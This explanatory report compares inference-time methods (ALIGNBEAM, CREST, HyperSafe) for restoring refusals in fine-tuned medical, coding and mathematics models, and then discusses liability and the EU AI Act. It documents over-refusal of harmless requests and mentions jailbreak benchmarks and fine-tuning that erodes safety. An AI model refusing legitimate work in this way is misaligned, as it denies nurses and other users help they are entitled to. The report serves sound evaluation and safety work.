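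ALIGNBEAM can also weaken a model that has kept its safety training. Chawla and colleagues tested it on a version of Meta's aligned Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on questions about wealth management, one of the few specialised models in these experiments known to descend from an aligned model. ALIGNBEAM lowered the share of acceptable answers on WildJailbreak from 81.4 to 62.9 per cent, and the protected model declined 53 of the 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The share of acceptable answers did rise on two other benchmarks, from 75.7 to 85.0 per cent on Sorry-Bench and from 90.3 to 100 per cent on HarmBench-Contextual. A deployer who doesn't know whether a model is aligned could do harm by adding a weaker guidance model.

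The paper reports that ALIGNBEAM hardly affects accuracy. The mathematics model's score on GSM8K fell from 77.0 to 76.6 per cent, and the medical model's score on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The medical result is weak evidence, because guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25 per cent. The model was either failing the test completely or not giving its answers in a form the scoring could read, so the test could hardly detect any loss of medical skill.

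Both accuracy figures also come from a gentler version of ALIGNBEAM, which used one candidate answer instead of three, no judge, and a more permissive instruction to the guidance model. The large safety gains come from the full version, so the clinic-software firm can't assume it would get those gains and keep the accuracy.

### A guidance model that keeps writing

Gan and colleagues argue that mixing token probabilities has a more fundamental problem when the main model is specialised. A general guidance model is better at refusing but has less knowledge of the field, so its probabilities are unreliable wherever the right next token depends on specialised knowledge. One example is the stop token, which a model generates to end its answer. A guidance model that tends to add explanations can override the main model's stop token.

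The test used Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on 1,269 problems from GSM8K. BlendIn mixed in probabilities from four guidance models. In the table, "stop overridden" is the share of responses that continued past a stop token, and "buried" is the share that contained the correct answer but ended on a different number. All figures are percentages.

| Guidance model | Stop overridden | Buried | Accuracy |
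|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0 | 11.5 | 79.0 |
| Ministral-8B (same family) | 23.7 | 16.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 16.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 16.7 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 61.3 | 27.7 |

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent. The model could still do the mathematics, since 84.8 per cent of the responses marked wrong contained the correct number. In those responses, it reached the answer but kept writing and ended on a different number, which was scored as its final answer.

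The result is a good reason to test two models together before pairing them, but it is weaker evidence that mixing token probabilities is unsuitable for specialised models in general. Llama and Gemma overrode the stop token just as often as Qwen3 but lowered accuracy by only about three points. The collapse in accuracy comes from one pair out of four, on a test that scores only the last number in the output. A student would probably have seen the correct answer followed by some unnecessary text.

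ALIGNBEAM largely avoids this problem because it stops mixing after six or 20 tokens, long before most answers end. The problem applies to methods that let the guidance model intervene throughout the answer.

### Steering through hidden states

Steering methods add a vector to a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, usually along a refusal direction like those used in weight patches. One such method, SafetyLock, requires the specialised model's aligned ancestor. Another, InferAligner, can take its directions from a different aligned model, but the two models must have hidden states of the same size and a matching arrangement of layers. In practice, this limits it to models of one family. Neither method would suit a firm that can't identify its model's ancestor and wants to use whatever aligned model is available.

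Gan and colleagues propose CREST to address this problem. It needs some preparation for each pair of models, using 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts.

To choose a layer, the system runs safe and unsafe prompts through the guidance model and finds the layer where their average hidden states are furthest apart, usually near the end. It then picks the layer at the same relative depth in the specialised model. For example, layer 24 of a 32-layer guidance model would correspond to layer 21 of a 28-layer specialised model.

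*Mapping between the models.* The two models may use hidden states of different sizes, and the same number can mean different things in each. CREST therefore fits a table of numbers W that turns the guidance model's hidden states into approximations of the specialised model's. It chooses the W that minimises

‖H_b − H_g Wᵀ‖,

where each row of H_b is the specialised model's hidden state for one prompt, and the same row of H_g is the guidance model's hidden state for that prompt.

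To learn to detect danger, the method has the specialised model write the beginning of an answer to each of a set of safe and unsafe prompts. It then subtracts the average last-layer hidden state for the unsafe prompts from the average for the safe ones and scales the result to length 1. This gives the detection vector v, which points towards safe answers.

When a user sends a request x, the specialised model first writes a short *probe*, which is 15 tokens long for code and mathematics and a single token for medicine. CREST compares the hidden state h of the probe with v and calculates a threat score

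s = (1 − cos(h, v))/2.

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A threshold τ lies halfway between the average scores for safe and unsafe prompts in the preparation. If s is below τ, the model finishes its answer undisturbed. Otherwise the strength of the steering is

α = α_max/(1 + e^(−10(s − τ))).

With τ at 0.5 and α_max at 1.2, a score of 0.6 gives a strength of about 0.88. A score at the threshold already gives a strength of 0.6, half the maximum, so steering starts abruptly for a doubtful request.

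The guidance model then supplies a direction for this particular request. It reads the request with a safe instruction in front of it, and separately reads the probe. Subtracting its hidden state for the probe from its hidden state for the safe version gives a vector from where the answer is heading to where it ought to go. CREST scales this vector to length 1 and multiplies it by W to get a direction d in the specialised model's terms. For the next 50 tokens it replaces the hidden state h at the chosen layer with

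h + αρd,

where ρ is the average length of the specialised model's hidden states at that layer. After 50 tokens the steering ends and the specialised model continues alone.

The specialised model is a sensible choice for detecting danger because it knows the field better than the guidance model does. But this choice partly conflicts with the case for using a guidance model. Gan and colleagues use one because, they argue, fine-tuning has damaged the specialised model's own representation of safety. CREST needs enough of that representation to survive for v to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The findings of Guo and colleagues suggest that enough often survives in a model that has lost its refusals, but a model that never learned to refuse may have no such representation.

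CREST also fits W, the map between the models, to only 100 prompts. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, the guidance model in the main experiments, has 4,096 numbers, so many different maps would fit those prompts perfectly. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the map transfers a push towards refusal from one model to the other. Evidence for that has to come from the safety results.

Finally, Gan and colleagues state that CREST leaves the probability of the stop token unmodified. That can't be strictly true during the 50 steered tokens, since a model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, which the steering changes. But CREST does keep the guidance model's stop-token probability out of the mixture, and once the steering ends, the specialised model alone determines when the response stops.

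### What CREST gained

The table compares CREST with Nudging and BlendIn on three specialised models. Lower scores are better for code, and higher scores are better for the other two.

| Specialised model | Test | No protection | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Share of insecure code, 351 prompts | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mathstral-7B | Safe responses on XSTest, 450 prompts | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
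| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Refusals of unsafe medical questions, 466 prompts | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The clearest gain was in code, where the share of insecure answers fell from 0.18 to 0.14. Gan and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 22.2 per cent, a relative figure that amounts to about 14 answers out of 351. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between two independent samples of that size about one time in seven. Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so counting how many answers improved and how many got worse would give a stronger test.

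On XSTest, CREST beat Nudging by one percentage point, or four or five prompts. XSTest contains general requests unrelated to mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the method handles dangers specific to that field. With Gemma-2-9B as the guidance model, the score was 0.91, slightly worse than with no protection.

MedGemma already refused almost all the test prompts it was supposed to refuse. Gan and colleagues set its maximum steering strength to 0.02, a sixtieth of the value they used for code and mathematics. Steering that weak could hardly change the model's behaviour, so the unchanged score is little evidence that CREST is harmless to a well-aligned model.

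The medical test also rewards caution that a clinic might not want. One question is whether ice water can stop a seizure. The most useful reply explains that it can't, that it is dangerous, and what to do instead, none of which requires a refusal. The score also depends on whether the judge sees the start of each answer. When the researchers cut off the opening words, CREST's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.96. In 17 of the 24 cases that then looked worse than the unprotected model, the judge had not seen the refusal at the start.

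To check whether steering reduced the model's skill, Gan and colleagues compared CREST with a version that never steers. The scores for mathematics and medicine did not change, and the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changed by 0.01. This would be expected if the threat score rarely triggers steering on ordinary problems, and it is an advantage over methods that intervene in every answer.

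The HumanEval result deserves less confidence than the others. Without steering, the coding model solved only 26 of 114 problems, a score of 0.228. This is very low for a model trained to write code, which suggests that the test set-up failed to draw out or recognise working programs. If the test missed most of the model's skill, steering could have damaged that skill without affecting the score. A deployer should compare the figure with the score in the developer's technical report before relying on it.

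### A guard made for each model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses hidden states to decide whether the model should answer at all. The method attaches a small *side network* to the specialised model, increasing the number of parameters by 3 to 4 per cent. The side network reads the hidden states that a request produces and gives a score between 0 and 1. The user gets a refusal if the score is above 0.5, and below that the specialised model answers exactly as it would without protection.

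Training a side network for every specialised model would bring back the work that deployers want to avoid, so Aliev and colleagues trained a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 18 different datasets and trained a side network for each resulting version, using harmful requests from the public collection BeaverTails and harmless ones from that version's fine-tuning dataset. The hypernetwork learned to predict each version's side network from a *fingerprint* of that version.

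To make the fingerprint, the system runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field and averages the hidden states at each layer. A deployer with a new specialised model would do the same, pass the averages through the hypernetwork once, and load the side network it produces. This takes less than a minute on one graphics card, and the deployer needs no harmful examples.

Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on fine-tuned versions that the hypernetwork had not seen in training, in groups of four, covering 12 datasets in all. The table gives average percentages across the 12 datasets and also includes the one-example repair from Zhang, He and colleagues.

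| Family and measure | Aligned ancestor | After fine-tuning | One-example repair | HyperSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Task score | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| **Qwen2-7B** | | | | |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
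| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Task score | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

HyperSafe cut the average rate of harmful answers from between 19 and 31 per cent to almost zero, and every version gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 per cent of the requests. Neither AdvBench nor HEx-PHI was used in the training. Although the system generated the side networks from LoRA versions, they also worked on fully fine-tuned models. On four such models, they cut the average rate of harmful answers from 14.6 to 0.1 per cent.

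The one-example repair lowered task skill by at most 0.3 points in its inventors' tests, but by an average of 15.3 points when Aliev and colleagues tried it on the Llama models. The version trained on science questions fell from 86.6 to 18.8 per cent. Aliev and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have run the repair with settings that didn't suit these models. Even so, if the clinic-software firm tries the repair, it should test its model's medical skill afterwards.

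Aliev and colleagues also compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model for which they report harmful rates of 6.5 per cent on AdvBench, 6.7 on HEx-PHI and 53.6 on BeaverTails. The comparison is unfair to Llama Guard 4. The fine-tuned Llama models gave harmful answers to only 22.4 per cent of BeaverTails requests without protection, and adding a filter can't more than double that. The guard's figure must therefore be the share of requests it failed to flag, many of which the model would have answered harmlessly. HyperSafe had also been trained on other BeaverTails requests, which gave it a further advantage there.

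The main gap in the evidence for HyperSafe is over-refusal, because the experiments include no set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The task scores do give indirect evidence of the problem. A request that passes the side network gets the model's normal answer, so any drop in the score must come from harmless requests that the side network blocked. On AG News, a set of news stories to sort by subject, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 90.6 per cent, which means HyperSafe blocked at least 3.5 per cent of the stories. On Dolly's ordinary instructions, the score fell from 37.8 to 34.4. If the blocked instructions were typical of the set, about one in eleven got a refusal.

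A clinic's questions would be harder to judge than news stories, because a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from a patient planning an overdose. None of the 12 test datasets was medical. All the fine-tuned versions also came from aligned models, so the hypernetwork has never produced a side network for a model with an unaligned parent, like the real MedLlama-3-8B. The side network might still work there, since it determines whether to refuse and doesn't rely on the medical model's own ability to refuse.

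## Do inference-time methods avoid the same constraints?

With CREST, ALIGNBEAM and HyperSafe, the clinic-software firm does not have to repeat or change the supplier's training run. These methods help less with access, cost and tuning, and sometimes the same constraint recurs in a different form.

### Control of training

The firm could set up CREST or ALIGNBEAM without knowing its medical model's training data, settings or ancestor. If the supplier released a new version, the firm would only have to repeat CREST's preparation with 100 prompts. ALIGNBEAM needs no such preparation.

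HyperSafe spares the deployer from training only if someone else has already trained a hypernetwork for the model's ancestor. For each ancestor, Aliev and colleagues needed 37 training runs: 18 for fine-tuned versions, 18 for side networks and one for the hypernetwork, which has about 230 million parameters. That hypernetwork works only for descendants of the same ancestor.

Computing for this many runs costs less than one might expect. The 18 datasets contain between 208,000 and 233,000 examples, depending on which four the researchers held back for testing. Three passes over 220,000 examples of 300 tokens each would take about 21 hours on one A100, or a little over $60 at $3 an hour. The side networks and the hypernetwork would add to that cost. A supplier or research group could do this once and share the generator, but a firm that has never tuned a model could hardly manage 37 runs.

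A firm that uses a ready-made generator also depends on the data the generator's maker chose. When Aliev and colleagues left out the instruction-following datasets, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 0.05 to 4.88 per cent. They conclude that this kind of data matters most. However, they removed six datasets at once, and they also found that results worsened sharply once they removed more than four, so some of the rise may come from having fewer datasets.

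Methods with a guidance model create a similar dependence, because the firm can choose the guidance model but can't control how its developer trained it. Chawla and colleagues varied ALIGNBEAM's mixing weight from 0.10 to 0.75, and the protected model still refused between 17.8 and 20.2 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. If the guidance model causes too many refusals, the firm's best option is probably to replace it.

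### Access

CREST and HyperSafe need a model's hidden states, which only someone who has the weights or runs the server that holds them can provide. Gan and colleagues list access to weights as a limitation of training-time methods, but their own method needs it too. The clinic-software firm has this access because it downloaded its model, but an insurer that uses a closed model through an API doesn't, so it can't use either method.

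ALIGNBEAM needs only token probabilities, but it may need the specialised model's score for any of 50 tokens. An interface that returned only the few highest scores could omit the most important one. For example, a model that is very likely to begin with "Sure" may give "I" too low a score to appear in the list.

Nudging and BlendIn also work without hidden states. Gan and colleagues ran both through the text-completion interface of vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. A hosting company's customer could do the same if the host offered token probabilities and accepted partly written answers for the model to continue. A customer who receives only text is limited to safety prompts, guard models and risk reports.

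### Paying for every answer

Most of the work of retraining is done once, whereas most inference-time methods add computing to every request. Gan and colleagues timed 50 programming requests, one at a time. CREST took 1.3 times as long as the unprotected model, BlendIn 2.8 times and Nudging 7.0 times. Chawla and colleagues report about 2 times for ALIGNBEAM with one candidate answer and about 5 times with three. The one-candidate version achieves roughly 80 per cent of the safety gain.

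Suppose a company spends B dollars a month on running its model, a method multiplies that cost by m, and retraining would cost R dollars once. The extra running cost reaches the price of retraining after

t = R/(B(m − 1)) months.

The full search that the clinic-software firm considered would cost about $11,500, including labour. The table compares this with a serving bill of $10,000 a month, assuming serving costs rise in proportion to latency (the time each answer takes).

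| Method | Latency, relative to no protection | Extra cost per month | Days until the extra cost reaches $11,500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CREST | 1.3 | $3,000 | 115 |
| ALIGNBEAM, one candidate | about 2 | $10,000 | 35 |
| BlendIn | 2.8 | $18,000 | 19 |
| ALIGNBEAM, three candidates | about 5 | $40,000 | 9 |
| Nudging | 7.0 | $60,000 | 6 |

On these assumptions, retraining would pay for itself within four months for a company with this much traffic. The comparison overstates the extra cost of retraining, because the $11,500 includes 59 hours of writing tests and reading answers, which the company would need to do either way. Without that work, retraining costs about $8,000, and the training itself costs almost nothing if the one-example repair works.

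The result is different for a small firm. Renting one card at $3 an hour costs about $2,200 a month. CREST would add about $660 a month, which would take around 17 months to reach $11,500. If the card is idle for most of the day, slower answers might not add to the bill.

HyperSafe may need less compute to run than any method in the table. Aliev and colleagues don't report its latency, but its small side network runs only once per request and adds no computation per token to a permitted answer.

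### Why latency is a poor measure of cost

A server handles many requests together, so the time for one request doesn't show how many a card can answer in an hour. This matters particularly for CREST, which Gan and colleagues ran on Hugging Face's research software because using vLLM would have meant rewriting the method. The unprotected model took 4.6 seconds per request on the research software and 4.5 on vLLM, but the difference might be much larger on a busy service. If vLLM could answer five times as many requests per card as the research software, moving from unprotected vLLM to CREST would make each answer cost 6.5 times as much, although CREST's measured latency is only 1.3 times that of the unprotected model.

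The figures for Nudging and BlendIn may instead be too high, because more efficient programs could speed up both methods. Nudging called the guidance model about 31 times per request, and each call added nearly 0.9 seconds on average, enough time for the unprotected model to write roughly 50 tokens. Keeping both models' intermediate results in memory might make it considerably faster. BlendIn called the specialised model separately for each of about 270 tokens, and a better program could reduce that delay too.

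The guidance model also takes up memory, which latency doesn't measure. One as large as the firm's medical model would need another 16 gigabytes, so the firm may have to rent a larger card even if answers are hardly slower. ALIGNBEAM's usual guidance model has 3 billion parameters and would add about 6 gigabytes. ALIGNBEAM also uses this model to judge the candidate answers, so the firm could load it once for both jobs.

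Chawla and colleagues' timings have other problems. The paper lists a 6.61-fold slowdown for the mathematics model, but the times in the same row, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, imply a 4.6-fold one. Answers with a fixed refusal opening also took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long, although adding a dozen words should take hardly any extra time. Some of the measured delay therefore probably comes from the test program or from differences in answer length.

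In the same program, filtering requests with Llama Guard caused a slowdown of 4.1 to 6.0 times. The researchers ran it in a set-up designed for three candidate answers, so their figure isn't a reliable guide to the delay a filter adds in normal use. Normally, a guard model reads the request once and writes a verdict of a few tokens, which should take a fraction of a second on a good GPU.

People using the product will notice the delay even if it costs the company nothing. With three candidates, ALIGNBEAM increased the medical model's response time from 2.6 to 13.7 seconds. The system can't show any text until it has written and judged all three answers, so a nurse would see a blank screen for most of that time.

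### Tuning without training

CREST has at least six settings to choose. Gan and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured the share of their coding model's answers that were insecure. That share was 0.18 without protection. Bold marks the values they used for their main results.

| Setting | Values tried | Share of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steering strength | 0.8, **1.2**, 1.6 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.10 |
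| Threat threshold | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, **calibrated** | 0.10, 0.17, 0.19, 0.14 |
| Length of the probe, in tokens | 5, **15**, 25 | 0.16, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Steered layers | **1**, 2, 3 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.17 |
| Steered tokens | 5, 25, **50** | 0.17, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Guidance model | **Llama-3.1-8B**, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | 0.14, 0.16, 0.15 |

Two of these changes cut insecure code to 0.10, but one harmed the model's coding ability much more. Raising the maximum strength to 1.6 lowered the HumanEval score by 0.03. Fixing the threshold at 0.2 lowered it from about 0.23 to 0.05, so the model solved about 6 of the 114 problems instead of 26. A firm that looked only at the safety score would think the two settings were equally good.

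Some of the other differences may be noise. A change of 0.02 is about seven answers out of 351, and the probe results fall and then rise again with no obvious explanation. Gan and colleagues describe CREST as robust because the scores stay fairly close together. But every setting they chose, apart from the strength and the threshold, had the best or joint-best score on the same test that produced the main result. They don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing settings, so the improvement from 0.18 to 0.14 may be somewhat overstated.

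The published maximum strengths, 1.2 for code and 0.02 for the already cautious MedGemma, would give the clinic-software firm little help, because a medical model with weak refusals might need any value between them. Gan and colleagues attribute the gap to the different sizes of the models' hidden states. That explanation is hard to accept, because CREST already multiplies the steering by the average size of those states to make strengths comparable across models. The firm would therefore have to search for its own value.

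ALIGNBEAM also has to be adjusted for each model. The mathematics model, for example, needed 20 mixed tokens instead of 6. More mixing can make over-refusal worse. When Chawla and colleagues moved from 6 to 20 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of AdvBench requests rose from 93.5 to 97.3 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard also rose, from 22.8 to 32.4 per cent.

The wording of the guidance model's instruction also affects the results. The protected Llama refused 80.2 per cent of HarmBench-Standard requests with a two-line safety instruction, but 66.5 per cent with either no instruction or a 45-line one. The paper also gives two XSTest refusal rates for what appear to be the same settings, 40.0 per cent in the main results and 24.4 per cent in the test of mixing weights. Changing the random seed moved this rate by at most 5.6 points, so some other difference between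 the runs probably contributes to the gap.

Chhabra and colleagues report a more extreme effect of steering on harmless requests. CAST, which should steer only when a request looks harmful, raised refusals of ordinary instructions by an average of 61.9 points across five specialised models. ActAdd, a simpler method that steers every answer, raised them by 94.0 points. The researchers were promoting a weight patch and may not have tuned these rival methods well, but a small firm could easily tune them poorly too.

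Testing the settings can also take more computing than retraining a small model. Testing accounts for about 48 of the 54 card-hours in the clinic-software firm's 36-run search. An inference-time method removes the 6 hours of training but slows down the testing. At the reported latencies, testing 36 settings would take about 62 card-hours with CREST and 240 with ALIGNBEAM using three candidates. At $3 an hour, that is still only about $190 and $720.

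The main advantage of an inference-time setting is that the firm can change, test and undo it without a training run. If nurses complain that the tool refuses questions about maximum doses, an engineer can reduce the mixing weight and rerun the firm's 500 private test questions. Even with ALIGNBEAM's three candidates, this should take about 15 minutes of computing, plus the time to read some of the answers. If the new setting is worse, the engineer can restore the old weight. The firm could also use a weaker setting for nurses than for patients while serving both groups from one copy of the model.

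### Scores that depend on how answers are read

A firm benefits from quick adjustments only if its tests measure them correctly. When Gan and colleagues hid the start of each answer from the judge, CREST's medical score fell from 0.99 to 0.96, a drop three times as large as CREST's lead over Nudging on XSTest. In six of the apparent failures, the shortened text also led the model to continue past its answer and invent another exchange with the user, which the judge scored as part of the reply.

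The judge still made some errors when it read everything. When asked whether blood pressure medicines weaken the heart muscle, for example, the unprotected model and CREST began their answers with exactly the same words, but the judge called one safe and the other unsafe.

The choice between a judge and a phrase search can make an even bigger difference. Chawla and colleagues used Meta's aligned Llama-3.1-8B as ALIGNBEAM's guidance model. On AdvBench, the phrase search found refusals in only 7.1 per cent of the answers, down from 17.5 per cent without protection, while a separate judge classified 99.6 per cent of the same answers as harmless. They explain that Llama declines politely in words that aren't on the search's list. The list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", which may account for much of the gap.

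The phrase search can also misclassify a useful answer as a refusal. Its list includes "harmful" and "illegal", so a reply that correctly warned a nurse that a higher dose would be harmful would count as a refusal. Good medical advice often contains warnings, so the published over-refusal rates are less reliable for a clinic. The firm should score complete answers and have someone read a sample from each group.

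### Conversations, tools and wrong answers

Patients and staff often ask several questions in a row, but most tests use a single message. Chawla and colleagues tested ALIGNBEAM only on English prompts of up to 200 tokens and cut off answers in the safety tests at 150 tokens. Aliev and colleagues measured HyperSafe's safety on separate harmful prompts, and Gan and colleagues leave deliberate jailbreaks outside CREST's scope. Xu and colleagues, however, tested their agent against attacks spread over several messages.

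Chhabra and colleagues also tested longer conversations, but they used their weight patch and measured skill rather than safety. One measure was whether a model keeps following an instruction from earlier in the conversation. With the patch, the Gemma finance model's score fell from 29.4 to 13.0 per cent, while the Gemma medical model's rose from 10.1 to 23.5 per cent. The scores were low and did not change in a consistent direction, so they are weak evidence of how a patch affects conversation, and even weaker evidence about CREST or ALIGNBEAM.

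The experiments with CREST, ALIGNBEAM and HyperSafe also don't test tool use, such as searching patient records or ordering medicines. Tool use could cause new problems for each method. HyperSafe's side network checks the user's request, but a harmful instruction might arrive later, in a document the model retrieves. CREST steers up to 50 tokens after its probe, which could cover an entire command to another program. ALIGNBEAM could break a command's format if the guidance model starts the command differently. A firm whose product uses tools would have to test these cases itself.

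Finally, refusal methods don't correct ordinary mistakes. A nurse might ask a medical model for the maximum dose of a common painkiller and get the wrong number. The request is harmless and the answer may look normal, so a guard model that checks for harmful content would probably let it through. A general guidance model may not know the right dose either.

A model can score high on safety and low on medical accuracy. MedGemma refused almost every unsafe question in the tests by Gan and colleagues, but answered only 39 per cent of the MedQA exam questions correctly, with or without CREST. The test set-up may understate its knowledge, as it probably did for the coding model's programming skill. Even so, the clinic cannot tell from a high refusal score whether a dose is right. To find out, the firm needs to compare the model's answers with a drug reference or have a clinician check them before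 anyone acts on them.

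## Who is responsible for safety when the deployer cannot retrain the model?

If a medical tool tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, the clinic has to deal with the harm, but it only licensed the software and can't change the underlying model. The clinic-software firm can change the model but doesn't know how the supplier trained it. The supplier has the training data but may not know that patients use the model, and the developer of the original general model knows even less. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company that modifies someone else's model may see too little of it to find the risks, while the original developer can't foresee every modification. Partnership on AI warns that such a chain can leave nobody responsible for some risks.

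### Where the duty could fall

There are practical reasons to put duties on the original developer. These companies are few and well resourced, and many already do some of the work by limiting fine-tuning, watching for breaches of their terms, and leaving a margin in their capability tests for later improvements. Williams and colleagues want regulators to make developers consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. For example, a developer could fine-tune its own aligned model on ordinary medical data before release and report how many refusals remain.

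Many of the other controls stop working once the weights are public, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. A developer that faces penalties for other companies' changes might also forbid all modification, which would prevent deployers from repairing a model as well as attackers from breaking it.

A supplier that specialises a model is better placed to notice lost refusals, since it has the model both before and after training. Direct duties on such suppliers would let a regulator act against them without waiting for the original developer. These duties could range from registration and documentation to replacing safeguards that fine-tuning has damaged. The main objection is that suppliers are numerous and many are small. Williams and colleagues cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Costly rules could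 drive small suppliers out of the market or lead them not to comply.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers. If harm continues, they suggest a narrow rule for modifiers. This rule would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures.

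The word "knowingly" is a problem for specialised models, because the research on harmless fine-tuning describes suppliers who weaken refusals by accident. A supplier that never tested its model could truthfully say it didn't know. The condition about other reasons narrows this loophole, but a regulator concerned with catastrophic misuse might not count a medical chatbot that helps someone fake symptoms.

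Deployers know their users and choose what to offer them. In principle, tort law, the law of compensation for harm, requires everyone to take reasonable care. The clinic-software firm couldn't easily defend an untested product by saying it couldn't retrain the model, because it could still have tested the model, added a guard model or chosen a different supplier. But an injured patient would have to prove that a particular company had been careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually with little information about how the model works. A contract can also move the cost from one company to another through an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's losses.

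Partnership on AI prefers to divide the work. In its terms, the medical supplier is a model adapter and the clinic-software firm is an application developer. The table shows five of the tasks Partnership on AI lists.

| Task | Main responsibility | Supporting role | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Model provider | Model adapter | Harmful material is hard to find in very large datasets |
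| Test for safety and misuse | Model provider | Model adapter, application developer | Tests are costly and can't cover every misuse |
| Give guidance and safety tools to later users | Model provider | Model adapter | Nobody can make sure that users follow the guidance |
| Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Model provider | None | Enforcement is difficult |
| Label AI-generated content | Model provider, application developer | None | Users of open models can remove the labelling step |

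The second row fits specialised models poorly. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals, so the original developer's test results may not apply to the fine-tuned model. The adapter should be mainly responsible for testing the version it releases. Partnership on AI itself expects that adapters may need closer attention from policymakers as this part of the industry matures.

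### What model suppliers must disclose in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a *deployer* as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so the clinics are deployers. The clinic-software firm is the *provider* of the system it sells to them, even though it didn't train the model.

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must give the following information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems:

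- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its provider allows
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected them.

This would fill some of the gaps in today's model cards. But the list omits refusal rates, over-refusal and how well safety training survives fine-tuning, so a provider could supply everything on it and the firm still couldn't tell whether its model needs repair.

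Many open models are also exempt from this duty. The exemption covers models whose providers publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of exempt models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Deployers who download an exempt model can therefore have a weaker legal claim to documentation than deployers with less access to their model's weights.

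The exemption covers fewer models than the phrase "open model" suggests. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) excludes models whose licences forbid commercial use or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Partnership on AI notes that leading open models often have such restrictions, so some of their providers probably have to supply the documents.

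These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include Meta's Llama 3 family, from which the real MedLlama-3-8B is derived.

### The one-third threshold

The European Commission says a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

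Suppose the clinic-software firm's medical model comes from a general model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is the threshold. The firm's safety run takes 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about one three-millionth of the threshold, and even its full search of 36 runs would use less than one ninety-thousandth. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

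The firm may not know how much computing the original training took, since the model card doesn't name the earlier model this one was built from. If the firm can't estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The safety run would still need about 460,000 times as much computing to reach the lower threshold.

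Safety training is therefore unlikely to make the firm a general-purpose model provider. Even if it did cross the threshold, it would only have to document its own modification and the data it used, not the whole model, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

However, the same threshold can exempt the medical supplier from these duties. Training the model on a billion tokens of clinical text would take 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, a five-thousandth of the threshold, so the supplier would probably owe the firm no documentation under the model rules. The original developer might have to document the general model, but nobody would have to document the clinical training.

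The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, since training on 100 harmless examples can weaken refusals without coming near any such threshold. It is a poor measure of changes in capabilities too. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

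The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative and say that the European Commission's approach may change as the technology and the market do. The Commission's FAQ states the threshold more firmly, as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, but also says that the guidelines aren't binding and each case needs its own assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

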